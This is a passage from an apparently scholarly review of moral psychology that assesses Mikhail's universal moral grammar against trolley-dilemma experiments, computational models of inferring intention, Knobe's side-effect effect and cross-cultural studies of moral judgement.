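The Bystander and Footbridge trees differ in so many respects that we can't tell from opposite verdicts which difference matters. Hauser and colleagues used a more closely matched pair of stories that removes most of these differences. In both stories the side track rejoins the main one. Ned needs the man's body to stop the train, while Oscar needs only the heavy object behind the man.

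In Ned's tree, the collision with the man is one of the means, between turning the train and saving the five. In Oscar's tree, the collision with the object is in that position, and the collision with the man is a side effect. The grammar therefore forbids Ned's act and permits Oscar's.

The pair also shows that people don't rely on timing alone to tell means from side effects. Timing would be enough in the original two cases, because the five are safe before the train hits the man on the side track but only after it hits the man from the footbridge. In both looping-track stories, the train hits the man before the five are safe. To distinguish Ned from Oscar, a reader has to work out whether the plan depends on hitting the man, which Ned's does and Oscar's doesn't.

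People permitted Oscar's act more often than Ned's, which supports the idea that they represent means and side effects differently. But the grammar doesn't fit the verdicts very well. It outputs "impermissible" for Ned's act, whereas 56% of people said it was permissible.

A defender could appeal to the distinction between competence and performance, which *Universal moral grammar* takes from Chomsky. Competence is what a speaker knows about her language, and performance is how she uses that knowledge on a particular occasion, when she may be tired or distracted. Perhaps many participants missed that Ned needed the man to be there. But without independent evidence, this reply would excuse almost any wrong prediction. Researchers could test it by asking participants whether Ned's plan would have worked on an empty track. If those who answer correctly still mostly judge his act permissible,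 misreading the story can't be the explanation.

### Judging without being able to say why

Mikhail distinguishes the principles a person uses to judge from those she expresses when she explains her judgement. In line with Rawls's comparison, he expects people to follow moral rules that they can't state. If he is right, asking people for their reasons is a poor way to find out how they reached a verdict.

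In early work, Mikhail, Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke tested this in three experiments with a total of 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. They report that participants largely agreed about which acts were permissible, and that these judgements fitted the act trees, but that the principles people expressed varied widely. Participants were consistently unable to state the principles behind their judgements. Their judgements also shifted when small changes of wording altered the act tree, which often puzzled them. One participant wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

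Mikhail reports a chi-squared statistic of 29.0 for one comparison of the Bystander and Footbridge cases, with 40 participants. Chi-squared measures how far answers depart from what we would expect if the case made no difference. If half the participants judged each case, a value of 29.0 fits 19 out of 20 permitting the switch and 2 out of 20 permitting the push, or 18 and 1. The sample is small, but either result is close to the 89% and 11% that the web study later found with 2,646 people.

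The web study also has the most detailed evidence on justifications. Hauser and colleagues asked 597 people who had permitted turning the train but not pushing the man to explain the difference. An explanation counted as sufficient if it correctly identified any factual difference between the stories and said the judgement rested on it. The researchers set aside 267 answers that were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Of the other 330, only 30% were sufficient. The rest typically cited a "gut feeling", or appealed to the greater good in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other. People who had read moral philosophy gave sufficient explanations somewhat more often than those who had not (41% compared with 27%).

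The 30% figure depends heavily on the answers the researchers set aside. It would have been about 17% if all 267 had counted as failures, and about 61% if all had counted as successes. Leaving out blank answers seems fair, but it is less clear that answers with added assumptions should be left out, because someone who believed that the man's body could not stop the train had a good reason to forbid the push. The researchers suspect that people invent such assumptions because they can't explain their judgements, but a person could also have made the assumption while reading the dilemma. The sufficient answers also included those that cited physical contact or the introduction of a new threat, so fewer than 30% of people could state anything like double effect.

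For Ned and Oscar, the researchers first needed enough people who judged the two stories differently. Only 5.8% of those who saw both in one session did so, so the researchers wrote again to people who had seen just one of the stories and had either forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's. On average, 20 weeks had passed. Of the 207 who replied, 68 (33%) judged the other story differently. After the researchers removed unclear cases, 23 explanations remained, of which three were sufficient.

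Three out of 23 is striking, but hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected these people. Everyone they contacted had already given one of the two verdicts that double effect predicts, so anyone who judged the other case differently completed the pattern. Nobody in the group could have shown the reverse pattern, permitting Ned's act and forbidding Oscar's. Some of the 68 may have answered differently because they were unsure or had changed their minds over five months. If so, they had no hidden principle to report. Asking another group about the same story twice would have shown how often this happens.

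The 5.8% figure is also a problem for the comparison with language. Someone who has just accepted "the dog barks" will still reject "the dog bark", however similar the sentences look. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people gave identical answers because they saw two such similar stories in a row. If so, a wish to be consistent can easily override the grammar's output. Alternatively, people who notice exactly how Ned's story differs from Oscar's may often decide that the difference doesn't matter enough to change the verdict.

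### Three principles of harm

*The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compared principles that people can state with one that they generally can't. It examined whether people judge harm by action to be worse than harm by omission, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm with physical contact worse than harm without it. Each participant rated the agent's harmful act or omission in 32 scenarios, two of which were controls. The participants were 37 years old on average, and a quarter had some formal education in moral philosophy.

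All three principles guided people's judgements. When participants justified their ratings, they generally appealed to the difference between action and omission, and to contact, but not to the difference between means and side effects. This last distinction is central to Mikhail's account, so people's tendency not to mention it supports the claim by Mikhail and colleagues that people are "often" unaware of their operative principles. The participants could state some of the principles they judged by, but this is compatible with the claim, which was not that people are always unaware of them.

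Mikhail's rules can explain why people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Someone who lets a harm happen doesn't commit battery, and the rescue principle is easier to satisfy than the prohibition. It is harder to explain why people judge a harm more harshly when it involves physical contact. In law, a person can commit battery without touching the victim, for example by making a train hit him, and Mikhail's trees use the term the same way. His rules therefore treat killing with the hands and killing with a switch alike if the harm has the same place in the tree.

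### Personal force and the point of intervention

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues have long argued that the push in the Footbridge case triggers an emotional response that the switch does not. Their 2001 brain-imaging study compared "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone directly and up close, with "impersonal" ones. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail objects that nearly all the personal dilemmas also described violent crimes. By his count, 22 of the 25 met the basic legal definition of deliberate battery or murder, two more involved rape or sexual battery, and one described a negligent failure to rescue. The participants may therefore have been responding to the crimes rather than to closeness itself.

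This is a good criticism of that experiment, but it doesn't apply to a later one. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene and colleagues varied how the agent gets the man off the footbridge. About 31% approved of pushing him by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole. When a switch dropped him through a trapdoor instead, 59% approved if the agent stood nearby and 63% if the agent stood farther away. Approval was lower when the agent used personal force, meaning force that comes directly from the agent's muscles. Touching the man or being close to him seemed to matter little.

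Mikhail's rules forbid all four acts, because each uses a collision with the man as the means of stopping the train. The rules don't explain why approval nearly doubles when a trapdoor replaces the push. A rule that grew stricter with each battery might explain only some of the differences in approval. It would correctly rank the push as worse than the loop, since the means include three batteries in the Footbridge tree and only one in Ned's. But pushing with a pole removes the touch, which Mikhail counts as a separate battery, and approval hardly changed.

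Greene and colleagues also found that personal force matters little when the harm is a side effect. In one story, the agent runs along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off on the way, killing him. Although the agent used personal force, 81% approved, because his plan would work without the man. People judged the agent most harshly when he used personal force and the harm was a means. An account that considered only personal force would also fail, because it would treat this collision like the push. People seem to combine something like the distinction in Mikhail's tree with personal force, which his rules leave out.

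Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich proposed a different missing factor in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb* (2007). In their experiments, people were more willing to sacrifice someone when the agent acted on the threat, such as by diverting a trolley, than when the agent acted on the potential victim. Waldmann and Dieterich suggested that acting on a victim draws attention to what happens to that person and away from the people the act would save. This would explain why so many people accept Ned's act, since he diverts a train and leaves the man where he is.

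In familiar dilemmas, an agent who acts on the victim usually also uses the victim as a means, but an agent can do one without the other. Suppose the agent can roll a wagon into the trolley's path, and a passenger is asleep inside. The wagon would stop the trolley even if it were empty, so the passenger's death is a side effect and Mikhail's rules permit the act. Waldmann and Dieterich's account predicts that people will be reluctant, because the agent moves the victim into danger. An act tree already records whether the agent first moves the train or the man, so Mikhail could add a rule about this without changing how the tree is built, but double effect would then explain less of the pattern.

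*Moral Judgement & Rules*, a review of this research, says it is unclear whether psychologists should still assume that people use a traditional principle of double effect. It also warns that findings about harm may not apply to other areas of morality. For instance, people tend to treat even accidental incest as a moral problem, but they don't tend to condemn accidental harm. Mikhail's prohibitions require purpose or knowledge, so they would need a different form to cover such cases.

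### Which steps a computer could carry out

Demont, in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, points out that a theory modelled on Chomsky's must assign a structural description to every intuition mechanically. A linguist can't decide a sentence's structure case by case, because that would mean doing the work that the grammar is meant to explain. The table applies the same standard to Mikhail's steps.

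| Step | What a program could do | What a person would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sort the events into order | The events, including those the story only implies |
| Cause | Follow causal links from the act to its outcomes | The links, for example that a heavy man can stop a train |
| Good and bad effects | Mark a death as bad and its prevention as good | Values for other benefits and harms |
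| Intention | Mark what leads to the end as means and the rest as side effects | The end, if the agent may have had a bad motive |
| Legal categories | Label events that meet a definition | Whether someone consents, and which contacts are offensive |
| Deontic rules | Check each condition against the tree | The available alternatives and how to weigh unlike effects |

Checking the rules is easy once the tree is complete, and other researchers have written programs that apply versions of double effect. The weighing step is also simple in trolley stories, where the outcomes are certain and lives are weighed against lives. For acts that merely risk harm, Mikhail borrows a calculation from the legal scholar Henry Terry. Its five variables are how likely the harm is, how valuable the thing at risk is, how valuable the agent's goal is, how likely the risky act is to achieve that goal, and how far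 the goal depends on taking the risk. A programmer who uses this calculation still needs a way to obtain the five values.

The definitions of battery and consent raise the problem of open texture that McLaren found in engineering ethics. A program can apply "harmful contact without consent" only after someone has decided whether the man on the tracks would consent to a shove that saves his life. That decision seems trivial in trolley stories, but would be much harder for a surgeon with an unconscious patient.

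The causal step is the least complete, and mistakes there can reverse the verdict. In Oscar's story, the train turns, hits the man, hits the object behind him and stops. Someone could reasonably code this as a chain in which each event leads to the next. A program that treated every link as a means would then classify the collision with the man as a means and Oscar's act as forbidden. To get Mikhail's tree, the coder has to see that the train would have reached the object even if the man had not been there. People apparently see this at once, using what they know about trains and heavy objects. Mikhail's theory specifies the finished tree but doesn't provide a general procedure for deriving it from the words of the story.

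## How observers infer what an agent intended

In Mikhail's grammar, observers presume that an agent intends the good effect of an act unless there is evidence otherwise. The grammar doesn't specify how much evidence would overturn this presumption, or how observers should weigh it. This matters because observers see an act and its effects but never the intention. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, give the example of someone who raises her hand in class. The movement signals that she wants to answer, but it may also catch another student's eye, hit a person who is just getting up and create a small breeze. The movement itself doesn't show which of these effects she intended.

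### Reasoning back from a choice to a goal

Planning means working out what to do from what one wants and believes. Inverse planning works backwards from an observed action to the goals behind it. The observer assumes that people choose roughly what serves their goals, then asks which goals would have made the action a sensible choice.

Even infants seem to expect efficient choices. In a 1995 experiment that Levine and colleagues describe, infants repeatedly watched an agent jump over a wall to reach an object. After the experimenters removed the wall, the infants looked longer if the agent still followed the curved path than if it went straight to the object. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise.

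Bayes' rule turns this idea into a calculation:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

A goal is more credible if it was plausible to begin with and someone who had it would probably have acted as the agent did. Researchers first used this method to infer beliefs and desires. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) lists later extensions to inferring other people's emotions, how they balance costs against rewards, how much they value each other's welfare, and whether they are cooperating or competing.

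However, an observer can't infer what someone intends from their beliefs and desires alone. The agent in the Bystander case wants the five to live and believes that one man will die. An observer who knows this must still work out that saving the five is part of her plan and the man's death is not.

### The 2015 model of intention and permissibility

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for inferring an agent's intentions. Its model represents the agent's problem as an influence diagram, a network with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for choices, such as whether to throw the switch. State nodes stand for facts, such as which track the trolley takes and who dies. Utility nodes hold numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. In the Bystander case, saving the five people might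 be worth 5 to the agent, and the death of the one man on the other track −1. Throwing the switch also has a slightly negative utility, so she won't do it without a reason.

The program finds the plan with the highest expected utility and the best outcome the agent can foresee from that plan. The outcome includes everything she expects to happen, whether or not she wants it. To find what she intends, the program deletes part of the outcome from the diagram and plans again. If the best plan changes, she intended the deleted part. The program looks for the smallest set of deletions that changes the plan, so that irrelevant details don't count as intended.

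If the program deletes both the collision with the man on the side track and his death, the agent still throws the switch, so these are side effects. If the program deletes the five people, she does not throw it, so saving them is intended.

The test applies to whole plans. Suppose a trolley is heading towards one person on the main track, and five people are on the side track. A second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch looks bad on its own because it sends the trolley towards the five. But the model infers that the agent also intends to throw the second switch, so that nobody dies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expected people to find the first throw permissible for this reason, but they did not collect ratings of this case.

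An observer usually has to guess an agent's values, and the model represents these guesses as probabilities. The observer assumes a small chance that the agent wants the people on a particular track dead, and a small chance that she wants to kill as many people as possible. If her brother is on the tracks, the observer also considers that she may value all lives equally or value loved ones more. The model draws many imaginary agents according to these probabilities, works out what each would do, and keeps those who would have acted as the real agent did. The share of the remaining agents who intended harm is the observer's estimate of the probability that the real agent did.

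The model then combines this estimate with the outcome. Let p be the probability that the agent intended harm, and d the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

Intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (1 − p − 0.7)))

Lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × d))

Permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The first falls as harmful intent becomes more likely, and the second rises with the number of lives saved. Combining them gives the predicted share of people who will call the act permissible.

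### A worked example

This example uses the model's scoring formulas with invented priors and choice probabilities. Hank turns a trolley away from one man and onto two strangers. The observer thinks that nine people in ten mean well and that one in ten would kill as many as possible. A murderous Hank would certainly throw the switch. If the one man is a stranger, a well-meaning Hank would throw it 10% of the time, because he misjudged the situation. If the man is his brother, he would throw it 60% of the time.

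For the stranger, the probability that Hank is murderous is 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%.

| | The one man is a stranger | The one man is Hank's brother |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful intent | 53% | 16% |
| Intention score | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Lives score | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Permissibility | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Hank does the same thing in both cases, and the same number of people die, but in one case his brother's presence gives him an innocent reason to act. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that participants found the act highly impermissible when the man was a stranger and permissible when he was Hank's brother.

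### How well the model fits

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people online about eleven versions of the side-track story, with one, two or five strangers or the brother of the agent, Hank, on each track. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it "in order to" kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. Participants judged the act more permissible the more lives it saved, and less permissible if it killed Hank's brother. They were most likely to infer that Hank intended to kill when he killed his brother or saved no more lives than he took.

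The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97. A version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95, so the fit doesn't depend on having many parameters. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on answers they hadn't used to choose the parameters. All eleven stories used an ordinary side track, where the victim's death never helps to save anyone. The high correlation therefore supports the part of the model that infers what the agent wants, but it is little evidence about whether people use the deletion test to tell means from side effects. For that, the paper relies on the earlier finding that people judge the looping track more harshly.

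### The problem of closeness

The test also has difficulty with the looping track, where only the man's body can stop the trolley, because the result depends on which event the program deletes. Deleting the collision makes the plan fail, so by this test the agent intends to hit him, but the plan still works if the program deletes only his death, so she does not intend to kill him.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Because of it, the agent in the Footbridge case can deny that he intended to kill anyone. Someone who cut out a healthy person's heart for a transplant could likewise say that she wanted only the heart. Her defence passes the deletion test, but most people would find it absurd because the death is so close to what she admits to intending.

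Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that intending to hit the man counts as intending harm, which could explain why people judge the act more harshly. Like Mikhail's prohibition of battery, this gives a plausible verdict, but the deletion test does not identify a collision as a harm, so the modeller has to specify that separately.

The answer also depends on how finely the modeller divides events. If the diagram had a single node for "the trolley hits and kills the man", deleting it would ruin the plan, so the death would count as intended. If the two events were merged because death is certain to follow the collision, the same reasoning would merge the turning of the trolley with the man's death in the Bystander case, which is just as certain to follow. Every certain side effect would then count as intended. A complete model would need a rule for which events are too close to separate,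 and neither Mikhail's theory nor the 2015 model has one.

### The presumption of good intentions

The 2015 model assumes that few people want others dead. Levine and colleagues tested this assumption more directly. In their first experiment, Hank turns a train away from five men and onto one. Some participants learned nothing about his intention, some read that he meant to save the five, and some read that he meant to kill the one. They then chose whether his reason for throwing the switch was to save the five or to kill the one.

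When the story didn't state Hank's intention, 98% of people said that he threw the switch to save the five, the same share as when the story stated this. The act was judged permissible by 72% of the first group and 78% of the second, compared with 49% when the story said that Hank meant to kill. People apparently assume a good intention when none is given, so stating it hardly changes their judgements.

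Participants may instead have inferred good will from the act of turning the train, since a man who wanted people dead could have done nothing and let five die. In the second experiment, Levine and colleagues therefore put one man on the main track and five on the side track. When told nothing about Hank's intention, 95% of participants still said that he acted to save the one. This is hard to explain unless people start with a strong presumption of good intentions. Even so, only 30% called the act permissible.

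These results also allow a rough check on the permissibility formula. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives if p is the share of participants who said that Hank meant to kill.

| Story | Said Hank meant to kill | Called it permissible | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves five, kills one; no information | 2% | 72% | 86% |
| Saves five, kills one; meant to kill | 67% | 49% | 21% |
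| Saves one, kills five; no information | 5% | 30% | 73% |
| Saves one, kills five; meant to kill | 82% | 18% | 7% |

The formula's predictions are far too lenient when a well-meaning Hank kills five people, and too harsh when a murderous Hank saves five. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the participants were different and a forced choice between two reasons is a crude measure of suspicion. But the errors are large enough to suggest that the formula gives intention too much weight and outcomes too little. In the 2015 stories, the two tended to go together, since people suspected Hank most when he saved few lives. The formula could therefore fit the data well without showing how much each factor mattered.

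The third experiment tested children aged about three to six. They heard about a girl called Sally, who puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it to eat another child's. When told nothing about her intention, 66% of the children said that she did not make this child sad on purpose, compared with 60% when they heard that she meant to protect the five and 14% when they heard that she meant the harm. Again, the children answered much the same with no information as when they heard that her intention was good. However, 40% of the children who heard about Sally's good intention said that she made the child sad on purpose. They may have misunderstood, or "on purpose" may cover some harms that a person merely foresees, much as "intentionally" does when adults use it.

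### Knobe's chairman

The philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In a second version, the word "help" replaces "harm" throughout.

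In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) reports a study of 78 participants. Of those who read the harm version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the help version said he did not help it intentionally. Knobe found the same asymmetry with 42 other people, who read about a lieutenant seizing a hill without caring what happened to his soldiers. When this put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, 70% said he did not do so intentionally. Other researchers have since replicated this asymmetry, known as the side-effect effect, in several languages and with children.

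By the deletion test, neither chairman intends the effect on the environment, because without it the programme would still make money and he would still approve it. This matches most people's answers to the help version but not to the harm version.

This seems to clash with the presumption of good intentions as well, since people call the bad effect intentional and the good one unintentional. Levine and colleagues point out that the chairman reveals something about his attitude by announcing his indifference, whereas Hank reveals nothing. They also note that the effect is much weaker when researchers ask whether it was the chairman's "intention" to cause harm than when they ask whether he caused it "intentionally". The presumption concerns a person's goal, and people can probably agree that the chairman's goal was profit.

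### Whether moral judgement comes first

Knobe's explanation is that people's moral attitude to a side effect influences whether they see it as intentional. His participants gave the agents much more blame for harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) than praise for help (1.4). *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, reports similar asymmetries in whether people think the chairman knew about the outcome, decided to bring it about or favoured it.

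If Knobe is right, a model can't compute intentionality from the agent's plan alone and leave all evaluation until later. A small change could be enough to fix this: the program could mark each effect as good or bad, use those marks to decide what was intentional, and only then judge the agent. Mikhail's grammar already marks effects before it assigns intentions, because an observer can't presume good intentions without knowing which effects are good.

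A stronger version of Knobe's view, that people blame first and then adjust their view of the agent's mind to fit, would need a bigger change. In the first experiment in *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame* (Rogers, Alicke and colleagues, 2019), 93 students read about Melissa, who hears an intruder and fires a warning shot at a window. The bullet ricochets and almost kills a harmless neighbour. Students who read that Melissa was quarrelsome and widely disliked blamed her more than those who read this about the neighbour (6.8 against 5.0 on an 11-point scale). They also gave higher ratings for how far she should have foreseen the danger and how far she intended to injure him (4.7 against 3.2). The ratings were consistent with character affecting blame, blame affecting judgements of foresight, and those judgements affecting judgements of intent.

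A statistical chain like this doesn't establish the order in which people think, because each student read about Melissa's character and then gave all the ratings. Inverse planning also offers a simpler explanation. A quarrelsome person is more likely to want to hurt a neighbour, so an observer who is only estimating her goals should raise his estimate of intent. Rogers and colleagues found no sign that character affected intent except through blame and foresight, which favours their account, but this evidence is correlational too. If they are right, blame and the judgement of intention influence each other, so a program would have to start with a provisional reaction and revise it rather than make a single pass from intention to verdict. Researchers also disagree about whether emotion is responsible. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the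 answers about harm to emotion, whereas *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not explain the influence of morality.

Other accounts of the side-effect effect do not rely on moral judgement. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, tested children aged four and five and concluded that the effect is not specific to moral norms. Nanay, in *Morality or Modality?*, proposes that people call a foreseen side effect intentional if the agent might have acted differently had she not ignored it. A chairman who took harm to the environment seriously might have cancelled the programme, whereas taking a benefit seriously would have given him even more reason to approve it.

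Nanay's proposal would be easy to add to the 2015 model. Instead of deleting the environment from the diagram, the program would raise the value that the chairman places on it and check whether the plan changes. Intention could still come before the moral verdict, but the model would have two outputs, one for what the agent aimed at and another for what people call intentional. The new test might give the wrong answer in the Bystander case, though. If the agent had valued the one man's life enough, she would have left the switch alone, so the test could classify his death as intentional. The modeller would have to specify how much weight counts as taking something seriously.

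Some critics think Knobe's participants didn't really mean that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. They may have said so to express disapproval, because denying it might sound like excusing him. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, ran six studies on the effect. In four, judgements of intentionality varied with what the agent desired, for both moral and non-moral actions. In the other two, people could choose among several descriptions of what the agent did, and they rarely chose one that described the side effect as intentional. They distinguished causing harm knowingly from causing it intentionally.

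In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler asked 67 people to rank four statements. Each statement addressed whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and whether he did so knowingly and deserved blame. People could therefore condemn him without calling the harm intentional. Even so, 52% ranked first the statement that he was to blame and harmed the environment both knowingly and intentionally, compared with 21% for the statement that he was to blame and acted knowingly but not intentionally. A wish to express disapproval doesn't explain this preference well.

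The two sets of results may be compatible, because people may think "knowingly" is the best description but also accept "intentionally". Guglielmo and Malle's participants could choose the better description. With the statements that Sytsma and colleagues used, participants who ranked the chairman's knowledge and blame highly still had to decide whether "intentionally" applied.

If Guglielmo and Malle are right, a model can compute intention first, provided that it represents knowledge separately and its builder tests it with the right question. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about purpose: whether Hank threw the switch "in order to" kill. Hardly anyone would say that the chairman started the programme in order to harm the environment, so his case need not be a problem for a model of purpose, though it remains one for a model that measures intention by what people call "intentional".

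## Whether moral rules are innate, universal or learned

Adults who read the Footbridge story can tell a means from a side effect and judge by rules they mostly can't state, though they could do neither as babies. Mikhail and others who compare morality with language think some of this ability must be innate, because children get too little evidence to learn all of it. Their critics think children learn moral rules with the same abilities they use to learn everything else.

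### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky made an argument of this kind about language. Children hear a limited number of sentences, and adults seldom correct their grammar, yet nearly all children acquire rules that cover sentences nobody has said before. Chomsky concluded that they must start with some knowledge of what a human language can be like. For morality, the argument runs roughly as follows:

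1. Adults judge by certain principles, for example that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect.
2. Children begin to judge by these principles early and without much effort.
3. Nobody teaches children the principles, and most adults couldn't state them.
4. The examples that children come across also fit many other principles.
5. A child with no innate preference among principles would often settle on a different one.
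6. Some of the structure must therefore be innate.

Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, notes that this argument depends on first showing that adults have a moral grammar. If adults' judgements don't follow the proposed principles, there is no reason to ask how children acquire those principles. Martin doubts that adults' judgements do follow them, because some people judge the standard cases differently from the majority, men and women differ, and people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Mikhail could add favouritism to his rules. The dissenting minorities are a bigger problem for him, because native speakers rarely disagree about whether a simple sentence is grammatical.

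The conclusion that some structure is innate also does not settle whether any of it is specifically moral. Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, accepts that every learner needs some unlearned structure, but argues that it could be quite general. He also argues that general learning goes well beyond the learner's evidence. For example, when a rat rests after exploring a maze, the activity in its brain's map of the maze includes short cuts that it has never taken.

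Railton draws a further objection from David Hume's point that rules do not apply themselves. An innate rule against battery would be useless to a child who couldn't recognise harmful contact or tell whether someone had agreed to it. Children must learn to recognise these things from limited experience and with little instruction. If they can do so through general learning, they may be able to learn the rule that way too.

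### What young children judge

*Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail) cites findings that children aged three or four use an agent's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result, and that children aged four or five adjust punishment to whether someone was the main offender or an accomplice. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that intentions affect how even eight-month-old infants evaluate others.

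The puppet-show experiments in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* suggest that young children's moral judgements are more than likes and dislikes. Three- and four-year-olds' answers followed a character's intentions when they judged how nice it was or whether it deserved punishment. Their answers followed intentions less consistently when they said which character they liked, perhaps because some children preferred the look of one puppet.

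None of this tests whether children distinguish means from side effects. Telling a deliberate harm from an accident is a different skill, since the agent in both the Bystander and the Footbridge case acts deliberately and knows that someone will die. The story about Sally, the squirrel and the cookies doesn't test it either, because the harm is always a side effect of the gate. *Early ethics*, a study of preschool children that draws on Mikhail's theory, says that very few trolley studies have involved children. Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie did test the distinction in a set of experiments, and they conclude in *Preschoolers use the means principle in their moral judgments* (2022) that preschoolers already draw it.

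This is important evidence that children judge by the principle early. They could still have learned it, because a four-year-old has already spent years watching adults blame and excuse people. Records of what adults say to children about harm would help settle whether they did.

### The same ranking, the same rates or the same rule

People in different countries might rank the trolley cases in the same order, approve of each sacrifice at the same rate, or reach their verdicts by the same rule. A universal moral grammar requires a shared rule, but approval rates can still differ. A shared ranking is only indirect evidence for such a grammar.

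The evidence for a shared ranking is strong. Awad and colleagues found the same order (Bystander, loop, Footbridge) in all 42 countries, with at least 200 people in each. They also review an earlier project with smaller samples. In 17 of its 19 countries, people preferred the sacrifice in Bystander to the one in loop, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11.

Approval rates differ between societies. Awad and colleagues found higher approval in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. They suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid a view that might make them seem untrustworthy. Rates also differ among small, remote communities. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, while *Beyond Trolleyology* describes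 a study in which indigenous people in the Yalimo valley in Papua favoured it less than Canadians did.

A shared ranking doesn't establish a shared rule, because different rules can produce the same order. Someone who objects to using people as means and someone who objects to pushing them would both rank the Footbridge case last. The loop case is more informative because nobody pushes anyone. In Awad and colleagues' data, the gap between the Bystander and loop cases was similar across countries with large samples, but the gap between the loop and Footbridge cases varied considerably. This fits Mikhail's theory fairly well, since his rules cover the distinction that seems stable and leave out personal force.

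In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of personal force by repeating the experiments of Greene and colleagues with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Participants rated how acceptable a sacrifice was, from 1 to 9. Greene's group had found that personal force matters most when the harm is a means to an end. The last two columns of the table show the evidence for this combined effect as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. The researchers treated values above 10 as strong evidence.

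| Group of countries | Drop in acceptability due to personal force | Combined effect, all exclusions | Combined effect, including people who knew the trolley problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.28 × 10³⁰ |
| Southern | 1.10 | 9.4 | 3.1 × 10⁶ |
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Personal force lowered acceptability in all three groups, so an aversion to it is probably as widespread as the distinction between means and side effects. The combined effect is well supported in Western countries but uncertain in Eastern ones, possibly because the Eastern sample was small. The exclusion rules removed 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, leaving only 323 people from Eastern countries in the trolley version of this test, compared with 2,971 from Western countries.

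A shared ranking might also arise without any moral rules. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* proposes that people everywhere value things similarly and choose the option they value more. American students rated how much they valued people and things such as a nun, a thief or a toaster. The researchers used these ratings to predict whom British and Chinese students would save and how long they would take to decide. In their model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for acting or for doing nothing, and culture can move the starting point closer to either threshold.

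The American ratings explained 93% of the variation in the Chinese data when the researchers moved the model's starting point 57% of the way towards doing nothing, but only 32% when they left it in the middle. They fitted the starting point to the Chinese answers, so only the valuations carried over from the American data. The model shows how people could share values and still approve of sacrifice at different rates. But the dilemmas varied who would die, not whether the death was a means of saving others, so the results can't explain why the Bystander case ranks above the Loop case.

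### How much intentions count in ten societies

Mikhail's prohibitions apply only to harm that an agent causes on purpose or knowingly. To test how widely people share this concern with intention, Barrett and colleagues interviewed 322 people in Los Angeles, in the rural community of Storozhnitsa and in eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. Participants heard about a man who struck someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or ate forbidden food. In some versions he acted intentionally or had a motive, while in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

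Overall, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa Island in Fiji. But almost everyone, including the people on Yasawa, was more lenient when a man hit someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reasons for acting play some role in every society, but that the role varies.

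The findings about individual societies are less certain than the overall result because each society had only about 32 participants, and each participant heard only one version of each offence. On Yasawa, for example, the comparison between intended and unintended poisoning is between two groups of roughly 16 people.

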